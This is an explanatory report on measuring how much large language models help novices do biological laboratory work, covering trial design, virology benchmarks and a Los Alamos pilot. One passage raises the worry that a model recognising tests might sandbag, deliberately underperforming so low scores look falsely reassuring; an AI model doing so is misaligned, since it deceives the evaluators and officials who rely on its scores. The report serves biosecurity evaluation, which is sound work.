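# Testing AI uplift in real laboratories: government capacity, hands-on trials and benchmarks in biosecurity

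## What is AI uplift in biology, and how can it be measured?

AI uplift in biology is how much better a person can do biological work with an AI model than a similar person can without one. The models considered here are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what they can explain about biology is dual-use. Advice that helps a student grow cells for a cancer project can also help someone grow a pathogen. The security worry is mainly about people whose lack of training has so far kept them from working with pathogens.

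Models now outscore most experts on many written biology tests, but those scores do not show whether a model can help an untrained person do laboratory work they could not do without it. To find out, researchers have to give people the same laboratory task, some with a model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who use a model and people who don't, so its size depends on what the group without the model may use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines uplift as the gain over what someone could achieve with public tools such as a search engine, open literature and community forums. On this definition,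 a model that only repeats instructions anyone could quickly find gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and another. The paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" presumes that people improve, and they may not. A beginner can lose a day's work to a confident wrong answer, and measured uplift can be zero or negative.

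Suppose a laboratory recruits 100 novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. Everyone gets the same benches, materials and goal. The control group has the internet but no AI model, and 10 people (20%) succeed. The other group has the internet and a model, and 15 people (30%) succeed. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, here 30/20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model made no difference.

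The ratio alone doesn't show the starting point. Going from 2 successes in 100 to 3 in 100 is also a risk ratio of 1.5. Chance also has a large effect in a trial this small. A standard 95% confidence interval around the invented result runs from about 0.75 to 3, so the data are consistent with a model that slightly lowers the success rate or one that triples it.

Real trials have to settle several things that the invented trial took for granted, starting with who counts as a novice. A large trial by the research group Active Site admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Because these populations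 differ, a result for one may not hold for the other.

It is hard to keep participants in the control arm from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after the day's session. If they do, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks. To prevent this, Active Site blocked language models on both the devices and the network.

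Testing novices with dangerous pathogens would be unsafe, so researchers use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. The Active Site trial used five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants did them in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 (BSL-2), the containment standard for agents of moderate hazard. How useful such a trial is for assessing risk depends on how well the proxy represents the dangerous task, which researchers have to judge because success rates don't measure it.

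Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities through prompting, tools or training for its users. If the 50 people with the model in the invented trial had never written a prompt, 15 successes might understate how much the model could help a practised user. If the model refused half their questions, the trial would measure the developer's safeguards as well as the model's ability. Active Site gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before randomly assigning them to groups, and used models without their safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous exchanges).

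### Knowledge and skill

In biology, there is a wide gap between knowing a procedure well enough to describe it and having the skill to carry it out. Much of an experienced technician's work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and is hard to write down. The essay *Tacit Knowledge* gives as its first example moving liquid from one container to another, the most basic thing biologists do. People learn the unwritten details by watching a colleague, and teach the next person the same way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likens good scores on written tests to memorising a driver's manual.

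Some historical evidence suggests that a lack of skill has held back biological weapons more than a lack of information. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon from them. Achieving production took five years, and required a team from the institute to work alongside the staff and long testing to fit the protocol to local equipment and conditions.

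The lessons of Stepnogorsk may apply only partly to AI. It was a production plant in a state programme, and a small group might attempt something much smaller. A current model can also answer questions, which a written protocol cannot, and can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed culture. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, argues that models can substitute for knowledge that used to be tacit and took decades to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this line of argument that a beginner cannot tell good troubleshooting advice from bad, and that even flawless instructions are still only text. She adds that some tacit knowledge belongs to teams and organisations rather than individuals. Trials in which participants work alone at a bench can therefore only show how a model affects individual skill.

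Both sides make claims about what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's help, and those claims can be tested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reserves the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical ability, as distinct from knowledge-based uplift. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* also identifies practical work as the main difficulty. It says that AI could well help with design, but that nobody can skip repeated real-world testing and that the move to the physical world is a "significant pinch point".

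### The ladder of evidence

Researchers can gather evidence about uplift in four broad ways, which can be ranked by how closely they resemble a real attempt. More realistic methods generally take longer.

The lowest level of testing is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which a model answers alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set, and the best models beat that baseline by up to 60%. The institute repeats each task ten times per model and often uses software to grade the answers. Benchmarks are quick to run, so it can test a new model soon after getting access and compare it with older ones. But because no user takes part, benchmarks don't measure uplift in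 the strict sense.

In the next kind of test, people answer the questions with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, over two months, though each answered many questions.

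The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an elicitation problem, meaning that people were not getting the best available help from the models. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a beginner will get from a model, even on a written test.

At the next step, people write plans with a model and experts grade them. Unlike answers to separate questions, the parts of a plan have to fit together. Gupta and colleagues compared three groups over two days. One planned without a model on the first day and revised with a model on the second, one planned without a model throughout, and one had the model from the start. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving an existing one. The graders did not know which group had written which plan. Uplift met the study's threshold for confirmation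 only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

UK AISI found a large effect on a narrower writing task. Non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this odds ratio is larger than the corresponding risk ratio. In the invented trial, the odds are 10/40 without the model and 15/35 with it, so the odds ratio is about 1.7, while the risk ratio is 1.5. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would correspond to a risk ratio of about 2.7.

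The two results are compatible because a whole attack plan contains many steps on which a novice can fail, while a single protocol is the sort of document that language models write well. Neither study had anyone carry out the plan. Graders estimated whether it would work, although UK AISI did check some AI-written protocols in a wet laboratory, where people handle biological materials.

In the most realistic tests, people do the physical work. A novice has to find the right bottle, keep the culture clean and notice when something looks wrong. The results depend much less on a grader's opinion, because the cells are alive or dead and an instrument can measure the product. Even these tests are easier than working alone, since Active Site, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to obtain.

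Measuring uplift through hands-on trials takes time. The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants and a task lasting about three days. Designing such a study, getting ethical review, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, according to the pilot's paper. The Active Site trial had 153 participants, who each had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the paper came out six months after the last session.

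### Who measures uplift, and who acts on it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, run their own tests before release. National laboratories are government-owned research centres, in the United States chiefly those of the Department of Energy. One of these, Los Alamos, has both working biologists and an office for national-security AI. CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, is the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, was set up in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. Private groups such as Active Site run trials with outside money. Active Site's funding came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

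Governments care about uplift because decisions to release models already depend on claims about it. The large developers have published safety frameworks that tie deployment to risk thresholds, and Gupta and colleagues read most of them as requiring evidence about what non-experts can do with the model. Amazon used the results of the Gupta study in its decisions about safeguards and deployment. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's novice trials on bioweapons acquisition contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level in 2025. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

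Officials who advise ministers or write rules rely on the same evidence. If they underrate uplift, a dangerous capability may reach the public without adequate safeguards. If they overrate it, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the result is costly programmes that do not work and restrictions on useful medicine and industry. For now, many decisions are made under uncertainty. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the international expert report *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models in 2025 after failing to rule out that they could help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards as a precaution. A laboratory trial could reduce that uncertainty, but Romero-Severson and colleagues do not think one is feasible for every new release.

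## What can a biology benchmark tell a government, and what can it not?

A biology benchmark measures a model's knowledge of a defined area of laboratory work. A low score gives some reassurance, because a model can't provide knowledge it doesn't have, but a high score doesn't show whether a user gains any skill. The best models overtook human experts on a leading virology test in 2025, so most of the scores governments now have to interpret are high.

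### How the tests work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the closest thing to a shared standard. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, built it with the Center for AI Safety and others. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions. The questions describe an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT scores, says the test targets knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web. Its topics include isolating viruses, modifying them genetically and growing tissue cultures. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

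Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Blind guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Even people who know the subject well score low on this format. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only about 21% of the time.

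That helps to explain the expert baseline, the human score that testers compare models with. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, according to OODA Loop's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Zhang and colleagues report that experts saw each question for the first time, had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and would ask a colleague. "Outperforms experts" therefore means that a model outscores experts working alone under a time limit, many of whom answered only some of the questions.

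LAB-Bench has a different purpose. Rodriques (2024) explained that most science tests measured knowledge, whereas this one would measure whether models could do research tasks, such as extracting information. FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research, released it in July 2024 with 2,457 questions in eight categories. Each question has a single correct option, which makes grading easy but rewards guessing more than the VCT does. FutureHouse published the questions, so later models may have been trained on them.

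*LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor, requires models to give open answers and to find documents or work with files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model, than on the matching parts of the original. Much of the earlier success evidently depended on how the questions were asked. Open answers are also difficult to grade, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph of laboratory advice is right. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used a language model as the grader and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

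### From 2025 to the current models

When the VCT came out in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and the leading model beat 94% of the virologists. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each, and found that performance improved dramatically between late 2022 and April 2025. Developers responded to the VCT results before publication. According to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, xAI promised virology safeguards for future versions of Grok, and OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological risks to the models it was releasing.

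Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the VCT and three related tests, with these results.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
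| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on selected pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

On the first three tests, the model outscored every expert who had taken them. One person outscored it on World Class Bio but answered only two questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the next OpenAI model's score on the VCT at about 54%.

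Newer models don't always score higher. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November 2026 models did slightly worse on the biology tests for the company's "High" risk level and slightly better on the tests for the level above. OpenAI still rated both models High for biological and chemical capability.

### Ruling out, and why it stopped working

A low score on a biology benchmark implies that a model can't give a novice much help if two premises are true. The model must need the relevant knowledge to give the novice a skill, and the low score must show that it lacks that knowledge. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice can use it, because the novice must also ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand.

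The asymmetry is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives novices dangerous help. Suppose 95% of models that give such help outscore the experts, as do 30% of models that don't. If the new model scores below the experts, the officials' estimate falls to under 2%. If it scores above them, the estimate rises to about 44%, which is a reason to investigate but well short of proof.

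If the whole field improves, all of the dangerous models and 98% of the harmless ones might outscore the experts. A high score would then leave the estimated chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, almost exactly where it started. A low score would still be reassuring, but hardly any new frontier model would get one. Losing that reassurance would not show that any model is dangerous.

A benchmark is called saturated when it stops being informative, usually because models score so close to 100% that it can't distinguish between them. The VCT is not close to that point. Its best score is somewhere above 50%, and it can still rank models. But it is saturated in a second sense, because comparing a model's score with experts' scores can no longer clear the model, and that is the use that matters most for a release decision.

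RAND looked at the problem question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

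where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and two models with abilities of 4 and 5. On a question of difficulty 0 they succeed 98% and 99% of the time, so the answer says almost nothing about which is better. On a question of difficulty 4.5 they succeed 38% and 62% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer give useful information about current models. A harder group still does, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average over all the questions would understate those gains because it includes easy questions that every model gets right. A government should therefore ask which questions a new model can answer that its predecessors couldn't. Experts have to judge whether those questions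 track risk, since test scores alone can't confirm it.

Even a low score needs checking before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong, Opus 4 would have scored under 10% and looked much weaker than the experts, who averaged 31% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. A user who got around the refusals would have found a very knowledgeable model. Thezvi raises a related worry about GPT-6.2, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its low score would also be falsely reassuring.

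The expert baseline is also an odd threshold if the worry is about novices. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT. A model that scored 15% would fall well below the experts but still score about three times as high as those novices, and it might help them a good deal.

SecureBio says the VCT covers tacit knowledge, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) lists a written test called TroubleshootingBench under the same heading. Such tests can cover know-how that is missing from published papers. But they can't cover know-how that people can gain only by practice, because a virologist has to be able to put it into a written question with a correct answer.

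### What happens when novices take the tests

Zhang and colleagues' novice study, published in February 2026, goes a step further by testing whether users can draw on the models' knowledge. In one of its two cohorts, ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science did six written task sets: the four SecureBio tests in the table above, LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Each person alternated between using models and using only the internet.

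The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did one long task and were randomly assigned to work with or without models. Their tasks came from the remaining two sets: the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, which includes writing code for a laboratory robot, and Long-Form Virology, a design challenge.

The headline result is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. In absolute terms, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by 3.4 and the odds of a correct answer by 3.9. The paper labels its confidence interval an odds ratio, so the 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, and accuracy itself probably rose by somewhat less than 4.16 times.

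The gain is still large. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, more than five times the score of novices with only the internet and above the experts' 22.2%. They beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

Novices showed no gain from using models on Long-Form Virology. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, models helped people on the other tasks partly by helping them find the right source. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the prompt and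 the models refused some requests.

Novices using the models sometimes scored far below the models working alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly double what novices scored with their help. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5% and the novices using them scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone.

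Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most people tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But when novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. That fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, although here the beginners would often have done better to accept the advice. Misplaced confidence is also more serious in a laboratory, where it can waste weeks of work rather than lose a mark.

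The samples are small. The written results come from only ten people, so they give a good picture of how those ten performed but a poor one of how much the benefit varies from person to person. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in starting ability, but it doesn't make the ten representative of novices in general. The second cohort is larger, but its 47 people were divided between two task sets and two conditions, which leaves about twelve in each group and fewer for any single task.

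Unusually for novices, some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably helped them get more out of the models. Participants knew whether they had a model, so their expectations may have affected their effort. A few found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data early on Humanity's Last Exam. The true effect is still unlikely to be zero, given gains on seven of the eight task sets, but these problems make the exact multiple a weak basis for policy, especially for a different group of people.

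### The case for benchmarks anyway

Benchmarks have practical advantages over any study with human participants. In one week of access to GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio got results on the four written tests and on two sets of tasks in which the model used software tools. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters for the assessment.

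A benchmark is also easy to repeat. SecureBio ran the VCT at least ten times per model and reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% with a margin of 0.3 points. That margin covers only the variation between runs on the same 322 questions. Treating the questions as a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio might have asked gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. A two-point lead on the VCT is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at virology than another.

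A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a government can compare developers and track progress over time. The VCT suits this purpose because developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum. Testers can also keep a benchmark out of training data by never publishing it, so a high score can't come from memorised answers.

### Tests closer to the laboratory, and to government

Benchmark builders know that answering questions is not much like doing research. In *LifeSciBench*, which presents 750 tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticize most biology benchmarks for asking narrow knowledge questions when real research is often ambiguous. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe a shift at SecureBio from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it adds to someone's ability to cause harm.

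OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes the benchmark's 100 routine tasks, in which an AI agent (a model that can take a series of actions with software tools) has to interpret raw experimental data. Older benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. Everyday laboratory data include failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations, which a novice would need help interpreting. The benchmark tests how well the agent interprets data, but it does not test whether a beginner could produce usable data or act on the interpretation.

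*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs and unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests the harder skill of choosing the next experiment. Its 20 tasks are built from real laboratory records. The agent sees the evidence that existed when the laboratory made a decision, chooses a next step, and is graded on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory actually did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models available, each met about 41% of the criteria.

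The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. So a model can fail to apply knowledge it has even when no human user is involved, and a test of knowledge alone would miss that failure. Twenty tasks, run once each, give only a rough score. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible choice because the laboratory chose differently.

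*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the system card's account of a more ambitious test, a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further instructions. It had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for what result would indicate concerning uplift. The VCT began with a human baseline that helped people interpret a low score, but a government that receives a result from this simulation has no agreed way to judge whether it is reassuring or worrying.

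DualChem is a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, designed with government use in mind. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions, which experts selected and evaluators with doctorate-level expertise reviewed. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, so the same answer could serve a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions. Scale AI has kept the data private to stop models from training on them.

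Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they answered most questions even when they recognised a risk. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

Scale AI's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get, but the published results don't measure this because they are scores for models working alone. They do give CAISSI evidence about what models know and how they handle risky requests, both of which are relevant to whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

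## What did Los Alamos find when novices used an OpenAI model in a laboratory?

In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to genetically engineer harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and an OpenAI model. The group with the model did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers learned more from watching people work. For example, they saw that novices got confused when a model's instructions included pressing a button that didn't exist.

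### From voice and video to text

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the project on 10 July 2024. OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information that could lead to biological threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*. That research used written tasks and a text-only model. The new study would take place in a laboratory and use GPT-4o, which also handles images and sound. OpenAI (2024) suggested that a novice could show the model the equipment through a camera instead of describing a problem in writing.

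The study also helped carry out a White House executive order that had asked the Department of Energy's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities. Los Alamos had set up a group to assess AI risks.

OpenAI wrote mostly about scientists using AI safely, whereas Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) stressed that nobody had assessed how multimodal models could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. In a statement in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI*, the laboratory said it was testing people at the bench because of the gap between knowledge and skill. OpenAI's announcement promised to test both experts and novices, but the pilot tested only novices.

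According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, and Los Alamos contributed the technical expertise and the experimental design. Two OpenAI employees gave technical help, but four Los Alamos scientists wrote the resulting paper. Most of the money came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, an internal programme that receives five to six percent of the laboratory's operating budget. OpenAI did not pay for the study. The laboratory's Human Subjects Research Review Board approved it, and all the participants gave informed consent. Independent review was particularly important because the volunteers worked for the institution studying them.

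The team first tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT that took in video, voice and text, but it worked badly. Some volunteers found that it interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some struggled to position the camera to show their workspace. The team partly blamed the interface, which was less refined than those of OpenAI's public products. For the main comparison, the team switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering).

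The switch removed the feature that was supposed to distinguish this study from earlier ones. The pilot moved from written tasks to laboratory work, but its results don't show how much a model helps when it can see what the user is doing. Readers could easily miss this because OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) still described the work as a study of multimodal systems. The Los Alamos team continues to think vision and voice will be essential to any AI laboratory assistant that helps people with little skill.

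The label "o1" needs qualifying because the team encouraged participants to use Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the internet in many steps and analyses what it finds. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that tool ran on an early version of o3, a later model. The card dates from February 2025 and Los Alamos was describing its findings by July, so the comparison probably took place in the first half of that year.

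In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rated o3 below the company's "High" capability level, which a model reaches if it could give novices with basic training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expected its next models to reach that level and was already adding safeguards. The Los Alamos paper came out in December 2025, so even a clear result would have described an older generation of models than the one OpenAI was worried about.

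### The task and the results

The participants had three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. They passed or failed each day, depending mainly on whether the bacteria had grown overnight. The team then used mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass, to check whether the bacteria had made the right product. Anyone who failed could try again, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

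The team wanted to keep participants apart as far as possible because it was mainly concerned about a person working alone, and participants who can see each other may copy each other. It acknowledged that a study of groups would need a different setup.

The paper's table of individual participants gives these results.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and model | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
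|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The paper's table shows two second-attempt successes in the control group, but its text gives a different number. The discrepancy doesn't affect the first-attempt result. In a group of five, though, miscounting one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

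The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups. On the first attempt, four of the ten people finished. Suppose the model made no difference and the same four would have finished in either group. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and in 55 of them at least three of the four are in the model group. Random assignment alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model about 26% of the time. Including results equally favourable to the control group doubles the figure to 52%.

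Researchers commonly want that probability to be below 5% before they rule out chance. With one success in the control group, the pilot would have met that standard only if all five people with the model had finished on their first attempt. Its data are therefore compatible with no benefit from the model, but also with a large one, so they give no reason to dismiss the risk.

The gap narrowed to one person after the second attempts. Four people in the control group tried again and two finished, while two people in the model group tried again and one finished. Only six people tried again, so this is a guess, but the model may help people succeed sooner, while those without it catch up through practice. If so, the model would matter less to a patient attacker than the first-attempt result implies.

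The second attempts may also have differed in difficulty. Two control participants have no first-day result in the table for their second attempts, so they apparently restarted from the second day, and one of them finished. Both participants in the model group who tried again repeated the first day, as did one control participant who had already passed it. Even a slight advantage from starting later could matter when the final difference between the groups is one person.

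*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, calls the direction of the first-attempt result suggestive but acknowledges that the study is too small for firm statistical conclusions.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's own public summary was less careful. It said in July 2025 that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or ill. It did not mention the control group, in which three of the five people finished without the model, compared with four of the five who had it.

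### What the observers saw

During the early tests, the multimodal version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on a piece of laboratory equipment that had no red button. The team named this the "red-button problem". It is an example of hallucination, in which a model's output presents something false as fact. An experienced technician would see the error at once, but a novice has to consider whether they have overlooked the button, are standing at the wrong machine or have missed an earlier step.

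The model made this mistake even though it could take in video, so video input doesn't guarantee that a model will describe equipment correctly. Switching to o1 with Deep Research reduced the problem. The red button mistake therefore mattered mostly while the study was being developed, and it doesn't explain who passed and failed in the final comparison.

A written benchmark could easily miss this kind of error. A model can answer many questions about a procedure from general knowledge, because the procedure is much the same everywhere. But machine controls vary by manufacturer, and a person at the bench needs to know about the one they are using. *Press the Red Button, Dave* adds that a confident error can waste hours in a laboratory and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

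Participants also had trouble with answers that were too long. A thorough answer may score well on a written test, but a person in the middle of an experiment has to find the one line that matters and may miss it. Long answers and an irritating voice can make a model less useful even when all the information is correct.

These are problems with how a model presents its knowledge, and a developer can fix them without teaching the model any more biology. A better interface could therefore increase uplift while benchmark scores stay the same. The Los Alamos team similarly warns that interface changes alone could raise or lower uplift. A laboratory result applies to the combination of a model and the product people use it through, and it can go out of date when either changes.

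Because novices struggled when they had to operate equipment, the team also suggested that developers could train models to refuse specific instructions for common laboratory machines. The pilot didn't test this safeguard. It would hinder students and new technicians, who need the same instructions, and would achieve little where a manufacturer's manual is available online.

The team considers these observations as important as the success rates and prefers detailed description to a formal test of whether uplift occurred. It also hopes that large trials will reveal situations researchers can turn into benchmarks. But observers can be biased too, especially when they can see who is using the model. The team recommends that several observers record independently, with clear rules about when they may speak to a participant.

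### Was it a good task?

The Los Alamos paper proposes choosing tasks that are safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. The pilot met some of these criteria much better than others.

Safety was the easiest goal to achieve because the bacteria were harmless and the product was a precursor of a common medicine. Beginners can still injure themselves with ordinary equipment, so the team says someone must watch them directly throughout.

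The pilot's main weakness was its low resolving power. The team uses this term for how well a task separates the two groups, and it is high when few people succeed without the model, because the model can then make a larger difference. In the pilot, three of the five people without the model finished within two attempts. Even if everyone with the model had finished, the risk ratio would have been only 1.7, and chance would have produced a gap that large about 22% of the time. The first attempt separated the groups better, since only one person without the model finished.

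A harder task would have left more room for improvement, but one that everyone failed would have been no more informative. Researchers may need a pilot like this one to find a difficulty in between.

Help from experts probably made it even harder for the study to detect any benefit from the model. Suppose that 20% of people would finish without a model and 50% with one, and that expert help lets half of those who would otherwise fail succeed. The success rates become 60% and 75%, and the risk ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25, even though the model is just as useful. The group without the model gains more from the experts because more of its members would otherwise fail.

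Expert help also makes the situation less realistic, because the lone novice the team had in mind would have nobody to ask. But without it, a participant might get stuck on the first morning and go home, and the researchers would learn nothing about how that person would handle the later steps. If observers record every request for help, they can compare how often each group needed an expert, which would itself be a useful measure of uplift.

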